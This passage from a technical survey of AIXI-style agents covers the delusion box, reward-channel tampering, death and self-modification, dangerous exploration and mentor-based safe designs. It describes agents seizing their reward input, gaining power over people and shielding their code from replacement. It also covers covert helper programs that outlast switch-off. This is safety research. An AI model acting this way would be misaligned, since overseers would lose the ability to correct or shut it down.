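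The extension to many rounds is weaker. Its proof requires the penalty for acting without approval to exceed anything the agent could gain later by doing so. With γ = 0.9, the bound on later gains is 18 times the largest possible reward for one round, while the penalty is always less than twice that reward. No choice of weights meets the requirement when γ is 0.5 or more. Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards in that case.

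## How AIXI treats its reward signal, its death and its own code

Nayebi's no-go result assumes an agent that can raise its own reward, and nothing in AIXI's definition rules this out. AIXI receives its reward as a number in its observations. It takes the actions it expects to make this number highest, whether they accomplish the task or change the number directly. The definition also fixes how AIXI values its death and prevents its actions from changing its own program.

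### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies an agent that can edit what it observes, using a device called a delusion box. The box represents any shortcut that gives an agent high reward without the work its designers intended, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a short program to the box. The box runs the program on the world's response, and the agent observes only the result.

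Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan in the same way but pursue different things. AIXI is an agent of the reward-seeking kind.

| Agent | What it pursues | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | High reward | Yes, to make every reward 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Evidence that it has reached a goal, as early as possible | Yes, to fake the evidence |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Yes, to make them predictable |
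| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible worlds as it can | Not consistently |

Suppose the reward-seeking agent believes with probability P that it has a box, and that honest work would then earn it r per step. Using the box is worth at least P, because the reward is always 1 if the box exists. Honest work is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if every world without a box pays the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

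P > 1/(2 − r)

which is two-thirds for r = 0.5. The goal-seeking agent needs much less persuading. It gets credit for its goal only once, and each step of delay halves the credit. If the goal takes ten steps of real work and the box can fake the evidence in three, a probability above 1/128 is enough.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the box. Suppose eight equally likely worlds remain, all with a box, and each unedited observation would rule out half of those left. Three such observations leave one world. If the agent programs the box to print ones instead, all eight remain, because the agent already knew what the box would print.

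Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not prove them as theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the version that has to learn it to behave similarly. They also assume that the reward-seeking agent has explored enough to think the box probably exists, but AIXI may settle for a good enough reward before it finds the box.

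They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. But such an agent only aims to learn, and that goal gives it no reason to spare anything its experiments might destroy.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations of the world, so they can no longer see it. The reward-seeking agent changes only its reward, so it still sees the world as it is and can plan to protect its delusion box. According to the reference article *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so escape its users' training.

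### Intervening in the provision of reward

An ordinary reward signal offers an opportunity similar to a delusion box, though a less convenient one. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

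Two models fit everything the agent has seen. In the intended model, reward depends on the number on the box, while in the camera model it depends on the number in front of the camera. The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The camera model will pass this test because the agent's reward comes through the camera.

Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by improving the world. If it runs the test, it loses one step's reward if the intended model is right, and earns 1 at every step from then on if the camera model is right. With γ = 0.9, the test is worthwhile if the agent assigns the camera model a probability above 13%. With γ = 0.99 the threshold is 1.5%, and with γ = 0.999 it is 0.15%.

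Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that sufficiently advanced agents will end up controlling their own reward in this way. Cohen restates the six premises in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. The agent thinks of hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
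2. It understands what it can gain from learning and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large built-in bias towards the intended model.
4. A test to tell the two models apart is possible and costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent whenever winning is possible.

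The first four premises support the conclusion that the agent would test the camera model. The last two explain why its trick with a piece of paper would be dangerous. People would take the paper away, so an agent that plans far ahead has a reason to make sure they can't, and more power makes its reward more secure. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) had already reviewed arguments that AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including power over people. The six-premise argument remains informal, since several premises are only claims about what is likely.

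Critics of the argument doubt that trained agents pursue reward. They think reward shapes an agent's behaviour during training without becoming its goal, just as people do not devote their lives to maximising dopamine. Cohen replies that people also have innate drives that no reward taught them. An agent that must master one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each, has to work out where reward comes from and pursue it. Cohen expects such an agent to discover that the same strategy works elsewhere. This step is less certain than the others, because an agent could pursue the score in games and something else outside them. The objection does not apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition.

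The premise about bias can also fail. Cohen concedes that an agent that has only ever seen chessboards may strongly favour the hypothesis that the world is a chessboard, which is much simpler than a world containing a computer that simulates one. AIXI's bias depends on program length. If the camera model is ten bits longer than the intended model, it gets about a thousandth of the intended model's weight. An agent with γ = 0.999 would then skip the test, but one with γ = 0.9999 would run it. Which program is longer depends on the universal machine, so the premise is not a theorem even for AIXI.

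The agent has less reason to run the test when honest work already yields high rewards. At γ = 0.99, an agent that already receives 0.99 per step would test the camera model only if it gave that model a probability of at least about 50%. Short-sightedness also discourages testing, because an agent that cares only about its next reward ignores any later gains that could make up for the reward lost during the test. Cohen's "boxed myopic" agent combines a short horizon with physical containment. It cares only about rewards within one episode, and it and its operator stay sealed in a room until the episode ends.

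An off switch that the agent ignores in its plans is a weaker protection. Cohen points out that the agent could covertly start a helper program that would keep guarding the reward channel after people switched the agent off.

Cohen estimates that if people build human-level AI by 2070, there is at least a 39% chance that AI eventually causes an existential catastrophe, even on assumptions that favour survival. Of the remaining 61%, 48 percentage points come from governments or other groups stopping dangerous agents, and only 10 from the argument's premises reliably failing. The estimate therefore depends more on judgements about politics than on the theory of AIXI.

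### Death as missing probability

The universal mixture includes environments that may stop responding. If the probabilities of all possible next responses add up to 0.9, the remaining 0.1 is the probability of no response. An agent chooses each action in reply to a history that ends in a response, so without one it can never act again. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies:

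chance of death = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

where h is the history, a is the agent's next action, and the sum runs over every possible observation and reward e in environment ν.

For any policy, this kind of death provably has the same value as entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, because rewards that never arrive add nothing to the sum. A designer who never mentions death therefore still gives it a value of 0.

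This makes the agent's attitude to death depend on the range of its rewards. Suppose one action pays 0.5 at every step and another kills the agent at once. Staying alive is worth 0.5 and dying is worth 0, so the agent stays alive. Now subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. Staying alive is now worth −0.5, but dying is still worth 0 because a dead agent receives no reward to subtract from, so the agent kills itself. If death were an ordinary state with a reward of 0, the subtraction would lower its value to −1 and the agent would stay alive.

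Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment and can choose an action that means certain, immediate death. They prove that the agent avoids this action if its rewards are positive and takes it if they are negative. They tentatively suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, so that an agent destroys itself once it becomes capable of doing so. But they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, because it might choose a way to die that harms people.

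AIXI learns about death from a biased sample because it only sees histories in which it survived. If the true environment carries a 10% risk of death at every step, a rival environment could give the same responses in the same proportions but never kill the agent. Each step that AIXI survives multiplies the weight of the true environment, relative to the safe one, by 0.9, so after 50 steps that relative weight has fallen by a factor of about 190. Martin and colleagues prove that, in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on the path it actually takes approaches zero as long as it keeps surviving.

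AIXI can become sure that it will go on living and still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it. If it has always stayed away from the cliff, models in which the cliff is deadly and models in which it is harmless have predicted AIXI's history equally well, so their relative weights have not changed.

### Choosing what a terminated history is worth

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter let the designer assign a utility to every history, including those that end. In the example with negative rewards, the agent would stay alive if the designer gave death a utility of −1, and a utility of −0.5 would make it indifferent. The −0.5 depends on the value of staying alive, so the designer would have to set it exactly, as in Armstrong's proposal for the shutdown problem.

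Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to utility. Without this condition there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent that does not discount can claim a single reward, worth 1 − 1/t at step t. It should claim the reward at some point, but waiting one more step is always better.

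Wyeth and Hutter also question whether missing probability means death. It may only mean that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions, so the agent does not know what comes next. They study an agent that assumes the worst continuation in this case. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives 0 forever, and the result is the same as for death. If rewards run from −1 to 0, death would still give 0, the best possible reward, and the agent would seek it. The worst continuation gives −1 forever, so the agent no longer has that incentive. Under the worst-case assumption, adding the same amount to every reward does not change the agent's choices.

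The two readings can lead to opposite decisions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first step has weight 1/2, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. Always choosing action 1 has value 1. If the ending means death, always choosing action 2 has value 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. If the ending means ignorance and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Always choosing action 2 then has value 4/3, so the agent chooses action 2.

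Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability corresponds to an agent's actual chance of dying. They also concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

### An agent that can change its own program

AIXI's program is outside its environment, and AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will choose the best available action at every future step. AIXI can predict that the world will stop responding to its actions, but it cannot represent a change in how it chooses them.

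Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, relax this assumption by letting the agent modify its own code and letting the environment read that code. Their thought experiment, the Simpleton Gambit, tests whether an agent would modify itself to its own detriment. The agent can get an extremely high reward by turning itself into a simpleton that only ever takes one default action (LessWrong, *Simpleton Gambit*). An agent that maximises utility accepts, since no other choice yields as much.

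The danger is that the agent may misjudge the offer. Suppose normal work gives a reward of 0.6 per step, a genuine offer gives 1 per step forever, and a false one gives nothing. An agent that thinks the offer is 70% likely to be genuine accepts, because its expected reward is 0.7 per step. If the offer is false, the agent can't correct its mistake, because it no longer has the program it would need. This makes it mortal in Orseau and Ring's sense, meaning that a change to its code can end its ability to pursue its goal.

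*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* also lets the environment rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 as long as its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In one special case, the code can only stay the same or become that of a simpleton, which sets the delusion box to output 0. A reward-seeking agent that knows its environment can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step as long as it keeps its original code. It loses reward only if its code changes, so it behaves exactly like the survival agent.

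Even a small threat to its code then greatly reduces the agent's value. If people have a 1% chance per step of replacing the program, and γ is 0.99, that value falls from 1 to about 0.5, so the agent would give up almost half its reward forever to remove the threat. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways an agent could reach safety. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but only as a means to knowledge, because intact code does not produce knowledge by itself.

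Ring and Orseau argue informally that the reward-seeking agent will behave much the same way outside the special case. Their agent's code still runs on an external computer of unlimited speed. In *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring later removed this last separation by having the environment perform all the agent's computations.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove when an agent will leave its program alone. One of their examples is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that playing on is worth 0.6, and that after the change the agent would stop trying to win, which is worth 0 by the standards of chess. Its decision depends on how it evaluates the future:

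| How the agent evaluates the future | Value of playing on | Value of changing |
|---|---|---|
| With the new utility function | 0.6 | 1 |
| With the current one, ignoring the effect on its later moves | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| With the current one, allowing for that effect | 0.6 | 0 |

Only the last kind of agent reliably refuses to make harmful changes to itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that all its optimal policies are essentially non-modifying, even if it can change itself in any way at any time. It may still make harmless changes, such as replacing its code with a faster version that behaves the same way. The proof assumes that the environment does not react to the agent's modifications.

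An agent that ignores how changes to its program affect its later actions has no reason to prefer keeping the program to overwriting it, so it may overwrite it by accident. Orseau and Armstrong's agent does not learn to resist interruption because it similarly ignores changes to its policy. An agent that correctly anticipates such changes will protect its program, but it also has a reason to stop people from correcting a faulty utility function.

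The theorem does not rule out tampering with the reward signal either. An agent whose utility function is the reward it receives can keep that function intact and still use a delusion box.

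## Exploration where mistakes are permanent

An agent that is sure to become optimal in every computable environment has to keep exploring forever, and in a dangerous world this exploration eventually destroys or incapacitates it. Ordinary trial and error is enough to do this, without delusion boxes or rewritten code. Cohen and colleagues consider strongly asymptotically optimal agents in worlds that do not offer near-maximal reward forever. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated".

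*AIXIjs* had already noted that an agent in an uncertain world with traps cannot be asymptotically optimal unless it explores enough to fall into them. Researchers also knew that agents designed for low regret in trap-free worlds fall into traps when there are any. The theorem shows that even asymptotic optimality, a weaker requirement than low regret, is dangerous.

### What the theorem assumes

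An event is accessible infinitely often if there are

- a situation that recurs forever and that a program can recognise from the history,
- a computable deterministic policy,
- a number of steps k, and
- a probability ε above zero,

such that following the policy for k steps from that situation always has at least an ε chance of causing the event. For a robot that works beside a cliff, the situation might be standing at the edge and the policy might be to walk forward. An event that does not meet this definition has become inaccessible.

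Cohen and colleagues do not need an exact definition of destruction, which could mean that all future rewards are 0 or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose every means of destroying itself without losing most of its other abilities. The word fits badly for a chess program, which never had such means, or for an agent that has only been kept away from a hazard, for example by a fence along a cliff.

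The theorem's other condition is the No Heaven assumption, which requires the agent's value in the true environment to stay below 1 by some margin in the long run. The agent may still receive individual rewards of 1 infinitely often. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and γ is 0.9, the value never rises above about 0.53. The theorem needs this assumption because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum has nothing to gain from exploring and could safely stop. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq would keep exploring even then, so Cohen and colleagues say their results hold for these agents without the assumption.

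### The "try everything" lemma

The proof depends on a lemma that holds for any computable deterministic policy, any recognisable situation that recurs forever, and any number of steps m. With probability 1, a strongly optimal agent follows that policy for m steps in a row from that situation infinitely often.

Suppose the situation is that a lever is within reach, and the policy is to pull it. Suppose also that, with positive probability, the lever keeps coming within reach but the agent pulls it exactly n times.

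1. Define a decoy environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent pulls the lever for the (n + 1)th time. From that pull on, it gives a reward of 1 at every step.
2. The decoy is computable, because its program needs only the rules of the true environment and a counter. The agent must therefore be strongly optimal in the decoy too.
3. The histories in which the agent stops after n pulls are exactly as likely in the decoy as in the true environment, since the two differ only after another pull.
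4. Whenever the lever is within reach, pulling it is worth 1 in the decoy.
5. The agent's own value in the decoy stays below 1 by some margin. The No Heaven assumption guarantees this for the true environment, and the agent could do much better in the decoy only if it were reasonably likely to pull the lever soon. But an agent that kept a fixed chance of pulling would eventually pull, so in these histories that chance goes to zero.
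6. The gap between the optimal value and the agent's value therefore stays above a fixed amount at infinitely many steps in the decoy, which contradicts strong optimality.

The argument works for every n, so the agent pulls the lever infinitely often. It also extends to longer runs of pulls. If the lever stays within reach, the agent is infinitely often in a position where it has just pulled the lever and can pull it again. A decoy that gives its reward after one more double pull then shows that the agent must make double pulls infinitely often. Repeating this step extends the result to three pulls in a row, and then to runs of any finite length.

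The theorem follows quickly. If an event stays accessible, the lemma says that the agent carries out the k steps that might cause it infinitely often. Each attempt has at least an ε chance of success, so the probability that the event has not happened after N separate attempts is at most

(1 − ε)^N

which goes to zero as N grows.

### A lever with a 1% chance of ruin

Suppose that each pull of the lever has a 1% chance of ending all reward forever and otherwise does nothing. One pull is fairly safe, but the agent has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 pulls (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 (0.99⁵⁰⁰). A strongly optimal agent that could always pull the lever would keep pulling it until all reward ended.

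The theorem gives no estimate of how soon this happens. An agent that pulled with probability 1/t at step t would make only about 14 pulls on average in its first million steps, and would have about an 87% chance of surviving them. It would need about 10⁴³ steps to average 100 pulls.

Orseau and Armstrong's interruptible agent would reach that point much faster. It takes about 12,000 random actions in its first million steps, so with two actions to choose from it would pull the lever about 6,000 times. Even if an operator pressed the button at every step to keep the agent away from the lever, the agent would still pull it about 500 times, and its chance of surviving those pulls would be below 1%.

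Simulated agents also get trapped quickly. Cohen and colleagues tested Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq on 10 × 10 grids where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. These agents explored until they fell into the traps.

AIXI can decide that the lever is not worth the risk. Suppose AIXI earns 0.5 per step, γ is 0.999, and it assigns probability p to the next pull unlocking a reward of 1 forever. If the lever were harmless, a pull would be worthwhile for any p above about 0.1%. A 1% chance of ruin raises that threshold to about 1.1%. AIXI leaves the lever alone when p is below the threshold, whereas a strongly optimal agent has to keep pulling however small p becomes.

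This is why Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not find out and might be missing something enormous. An agent with a guarantee of strong optimality would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

The guarantee also endangers everyone else, because the theorem covers any event. An agent that keeps having some fixed chance of breaking its off switch's receiver, or of injuring a bystander, will eventually do so even if it has no motive.

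### Weakly optimal agents

Weak optimality lets an agent neglect opportunities that take up a vanishing share of its time. Cohen and colleagues therefore state their second theorem for events that are regularly accessible, meaning the dangerous situation takes up a positive share of all steps in the long run. A lever within reach at every tenth step qualifies, but one within reach only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does not. Under the No Heaven assumption, any event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, with probability 1.

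Their proof works for events that a single action can cause, such as ruin by the lever, but it has a gap for events that take a longer run of actions. A weakly optimal agent has to *begin* such a run infinitely often, but it may do so more and more rarely, so that failing to finish lowers its average performance by almost nothing.

For example, suppose γ is 0.5, "up" gives a reward of 0.5, "down" gives 0, and three downs in a row destroy the agent. Even in a decoy where the third down unlocked a reward of 1 forever, starting a run of three downs would have a value of only 0.5² = 0.25, compared with 0.5 for playing up. An agent can therefore always play up after two downs in a row, remain weakly optimal and survive.

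The gap matters only for runs that are long compared with the agent's horizon. For an agent with γ = 0.99 that earns 0.5 per step, the argument still applies to runs of up to 69 steps. The gap doesn't protect Lattimore and Hutter's first-consistent-model agent either, because its random bursts eventually include runs of every length.

### Is asymptotic optimality a good goal?

Lattimore and Hutter used asymptotic optimality to formalize the goal of an agent that starts with no knowledge and eventually learns to behave optimally. Some researchers still treat the lack of it as a defect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests adding exploration to AIXI, for instance by Thompson sampling, to reduce the problem.

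Leike and Hutter already doubted the weak standard in 2015, because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap, and they left open what a good standard would be. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. They think a standard is unsuitable for high-stakes uses if an agent in Hell can meet it, because a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state, so that early disasters count against the agent.

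In the Alignment Forum discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader raised the possibility that Bayes-optimality is a better standard, given the dangers of asymptotic optimality. Cohen agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and staying safe less badly, but replied that nothing guarantees it will strike the right balance. How much it explores depends on its prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

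The dogmatic prior supports this reply. If the lever also gave a reward of 0.2 per pull, a prior that predicts zero reward for any other action could make AIXI pull it at every step, and the agent would then survive about 100 steps on average. Ebtekar and Cohen likewise say that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them. A Bayes-optimal agent can therefore be cautious, but only if someone gives it a cautious prior.

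Another objection is that an agent can learn about dangers without running into them. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, argued that some exploration is safe once an agent has a good model of the world. People try unfamiliar foods without knowing whether they will like them, but they are confident the food won't kill them. An agent could likewise explore only where it is confident that no lasting harm will follow.

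This is sensible advice, but an agent that follows it gives up the optimality guarantee. Suppose a robot has watched a thousand other robots pull the lever and break. In the decoy environment, the same thousand robots break but this one gets a reward for pulling, so a strongly optimal robot has to try it. Observation can protect an agent only if the agent may assume that similar situations have similar results. Plaut and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, and it rules out many computable environments.

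Occasionally asking a mentor for help does not solve the problem in general either. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, without further assumptions, any algorithm either consults its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

One can also object that no real agent needs a guarantee that covers every computable world. A reader in the forum discussion pointed out that in some of these worlds the laws of physics change tomorrow. People are sure this won't happen, so they can act well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction, and gave the example of slowing down science in areas where a discovery might be catastrophic.

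The objection defeats part of the argument. If an agent may assume that the lever never changes how it works, it can ignore decoys that start paying out after some arbitrary number of pulls, and the proof no longer shows that it must pull forever. But this doesn't make the first pull safe. The Heaven or Hell problem involves only two possible worlds, both with fixed rules, and the agent cannot choose safely without outside information.

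In the same discussion, another reader asked which weaker guarantees would still be useful, and Cohen said there was no really good answer. His only suggestion was a theorem from the paper, which shows that Mentee, an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor, eventually does at least as well as the mentor. Every stronger guarantee for general environments that Cohen and colleagues know of dooms the agent to destruction or incapacitation.

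## Agents that hand control to a mentor

An agent can avoid dangerous exploration without giving up exploration entirely, because someone else can explore for it. Four designs give this job to a mentor, a trusted person or program that picks actions when the agent hands over control. The designs differ in when the agent hands over control and in what it may do the rest of the time.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues introduced Mentee alongside their theorems on destruction. Mentee's mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but people must be able to trust it not to cause the harm they fear. People would want a pilot as the mentor for flying and a surgeon for surgery.

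Mentee keeps two sets of weights. One covers possible environments, as AIXI's does, and the other covers the policies that the mentor might be following. Mentee updates the second set only after steps at which the mentor acts. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected value. It hands over with probability

Σ_m Σ_k 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × G(m, k)}

where G(m, k) is the information Mentee could expect to gain, k steps ago, from letting the mentor act for m steps. The sums run over every length m and over k from 0 to m − 1, and η is a positive constant. Each m contributes at most 1/(m(m + 1)), so the total never exceeds 1.

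This rule closely resembles Inq's. Inq looks for the most informative experiment, whereas Mentee calculates only how much it would learn by watching the mentor, and it learns about the mentor as well as the world.

If the effective horizon is bounded, then with probability 1 the chance of handing over goes to zero, and in the limit Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's. The first result holds because Mentee, like Inq, has only a finite amount to learn. Once little is left, it accurately predicts the value of both the mentor's policy and its own. It always follows the policy with the higher predicted value, so it cannot keep doing worse than the mentor.

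This guarantee has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality, because both values start from the history that Mentee has reached. Suppose "work" gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and Mentee's prior assigns a 60% chance that a single "jump" leads to a reward of 1 forever and a 40% chance that it ends all reward. The mentor always works, so Mentee learns nothing about jumping. Jumping has an expected value of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for working, so Mentee jumps the first time it acts alone. If the jump ends all reward, the mentor could do no better from there, so the guarantee still holds. Cohen and colleagues therefore claim only that Mentee's *exploration* is safe.

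The experiments tested Mentee on the 10 × 10 grids with permanent traps where Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling had done badly. On average, a fifth of the cells held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The agents planned six moves ahead with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

Over 20 runs, Mentee earned a higher average reward than the three other agents and its mentor. The mentor chose 6.7% of the moves (± 2.5 percentage points). The setting favoured Mentee because the mentor knew exactly where the traps were and its policy was among those Mentee considered. Even so, the mentor's random moves sometimes led Mentee away from a dispenser, and Mentee's probability of handing control to the mentor fell slowly.

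### Planning for the worst plausible world

In the example with the jump, a 60% chance of success is enough for Mentee to risk everything. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that needs to be much surer. It selects environments in order of current weight, highest first, until their combined weight exceeds a share β of the total. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case value across these environments.

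With β = 0.95 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the agent considers both worlds. Jumping is worth 0 in the worse world and working is worth 0.5 in both, so the agent chooses to work. If the weights were 0.97 and 0.03, it would consider only the good world and jump. With β = 0.99, it would still consider both worlds and choose to work.

An agent that plans for the worst case hardly explores, so it needs a mentor to show it what else is possible. At each step, the agent samples one environment and one model of the mentor, each with probability proportional to its weight, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that environment. The agent hands control to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, which might be uniform between 0 and 2. With that margin, if the mentor would achieve 0.8 and the agent's own plan has a worst-case value of 0.6,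 the agent hands over control with probability 0.1. It also hands over control whenever every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

In the limit, this agent also does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. It has a further guarantee about events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, and let μ_E be an environment that matches the true one until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two. If the agent still considers μ_E, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either picks another action or asks the mentor.

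The prospect of zero reward keeps this agent close to behavior that has already proved harmless, whereas under the dogmatic prior it keeps AIXI following a foolish policy.

The remaining risk is that the weight of μ_E falls so low that the agent no longer considers it. Cohen and Hutter show that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

the agent never causes E for the first time, where w(μ_E) is the initial weight of μ_E. If this weight is one in a million, 99% assurance requires 1 − β to be 10⁻⁸, so the agent may ignore only a hundred-millionth of its total weight. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true environment has gained weight by the time the agent takes over.

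It is enough that the mentor would not cause the event E and that some program could detect it within set limits on time and memory. Nobody has to describe E, or even recognise it when it happens. A supervisor who vetoes dangerous actions has a harder job, because a person may avoid causing a complicated disaster without being able to foresee one.

A pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin at each step to choose between two actions, heads with a reward of 1 and tails with a reward of 0.5. However close β is to 1, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent should outperform people more generally, because people often fail to exploit patterns in their experience that are at least 99% likely to be real.

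They also argue informally that pessimism discourages tampering with rewards. A pessimistic agent that considers both the camera model and the intended model plausible gives the trick with the piece of paper the very low value it has in the intended model.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect without searching for the worst case. Their agent maximises expected value under a universal mixture, as AIXI does, but the mixture allows a wider range of rewards. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the mixture also includes environments with rewards as low as −L, for some large L. The agent is like an employee in "golden handcuffs", whose benefits are too generous to give up. It has learned to expect rewards near the top of the range, so it has little to gain from change and a great deal to lose.

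At each step the agent picks its own action unless one of two triggers gives control to a mentor:

- **Safety.** If the highest value it can expect is −1 or less, a mentor acts for that step.
- **Exploration.** With probability t^(−1/3) at step t, it draws one of its mentors at random, and that mentor acts for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps.

Even a small probability of permanent disaster can set off the safety trigger. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to receiving a reward of −L at every step from now on. Its expected value is then at most 1 − (L + 1)p, which is −1 or lower once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 99, a 2% probability is enough to set it off.

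Exploration takes a lot of time at first. With γ = 0.9, near step one million, a mentor acts for 23 steps each time it takes over, and mentors make about 19% of the choices. By step 10¹², their share is below 0.5%. A longer horizon requires longer demonstrations, so with γ = 0.99 the share is about 70% near step one million and 4% by step 10¹².

#### Performance

Let the shortfall at a step be the value of the best mentor minus the value of the agent, or zero if the agent is better. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the squares of the shortfalls over the first T steps add up, on average, to at most a constant times T^(2/3) log T. So for any ε above zero, the shortfall reaches ε on fewer than about T^(2/3 + ε) of these steps when T is large, and the share of such steps goes to zero. Mentee and the pessimistic agent have no comparable rate.

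Ebtekar and Cohen call this sublinear regret against the best mentor. Regret usually means reward lost since the first step, but each shortfall here is measured from the history the agent has reached. The theorem also bounds squared shortfalls, which are smaller than the shortfalls themselves. The sum of the unsquared shortfalls could grow about as fast as T^(5/6), which still shrinks toward zero as a fraction of T.

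For this result to be worth much, the safety trigger must not fire too often. Whenever the agent expects a negative reward that doesn't come, the environments that predicted it lose weight. If w is the prior weight of the true environment, the probabilities that the agent gives to a negative *next* reward add up, on average, to at most ln(1/w) over its whole life. Ebtekar and Cohen extend this bound to later rewards and conclude that the expected number of safety handovers is at most

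L × ln(1/w)/(1 − γ)

Discounting is essential here. For an agent with a Solomonoff prior, confidence that all future rewards will be non-negative may grow more slowly than any computable function, but the agent becomes confident much sooner that rewards in the near future will be non-negative.

#### Stopping complexity

The safety theorem requires a measure of how novel a situation is. Ebtekar and Cohen use stopping complexity, which Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced in 2017 and Mikhail Andreev and colleagues in 2018. The stopping complexity of the present moment is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly at that moment.

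"Halt when the robot first pulls the lever" is a short program, so the moment of the first pull is highly novel. A program that halts at the 9,713th pull must also contain that number, which can take about 20 more bits. An ordinary moment in a long routine has no short description, so the program may need to contain the step number. Oddly, the measure also counts step 2⁴⁰ as novel even if nothing happens then, because its number is easy to describe.

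The stopping probability is the chance that a program generated by coin flips halts exactly at a given moment. A program can halt only once, so the stopping probabilities along a history add up to at most 1. For example, at most 1,000 moments in a history can have a stopping probability of 1/1,000 or more.

#### Safety

The safety proof builds a pessimistic model out of each program that halts at the right moment:

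1. Take any environment that fits the history and any program that halts exactly now. Combine them into a new environment that behaves like the old one until the program halts and pays −L forever after.
2. The new environment has predicted the past as well as the old one, so no observation counts against it.
3. Its weight is lower only because its description also has to include the halting program. The agent must therefore give permanent disaster a probability of at least a fixed constant times the stopping probability of the present moment.
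4. If this probability is 2/(L + 1) or more, the safety trigger fires and a mentor acts.
5. The same reasoning applies to the moment just after an action. The agent acts for itself only if its best action is worth more than −1, so it never picks an action that would make the next moment too novel.

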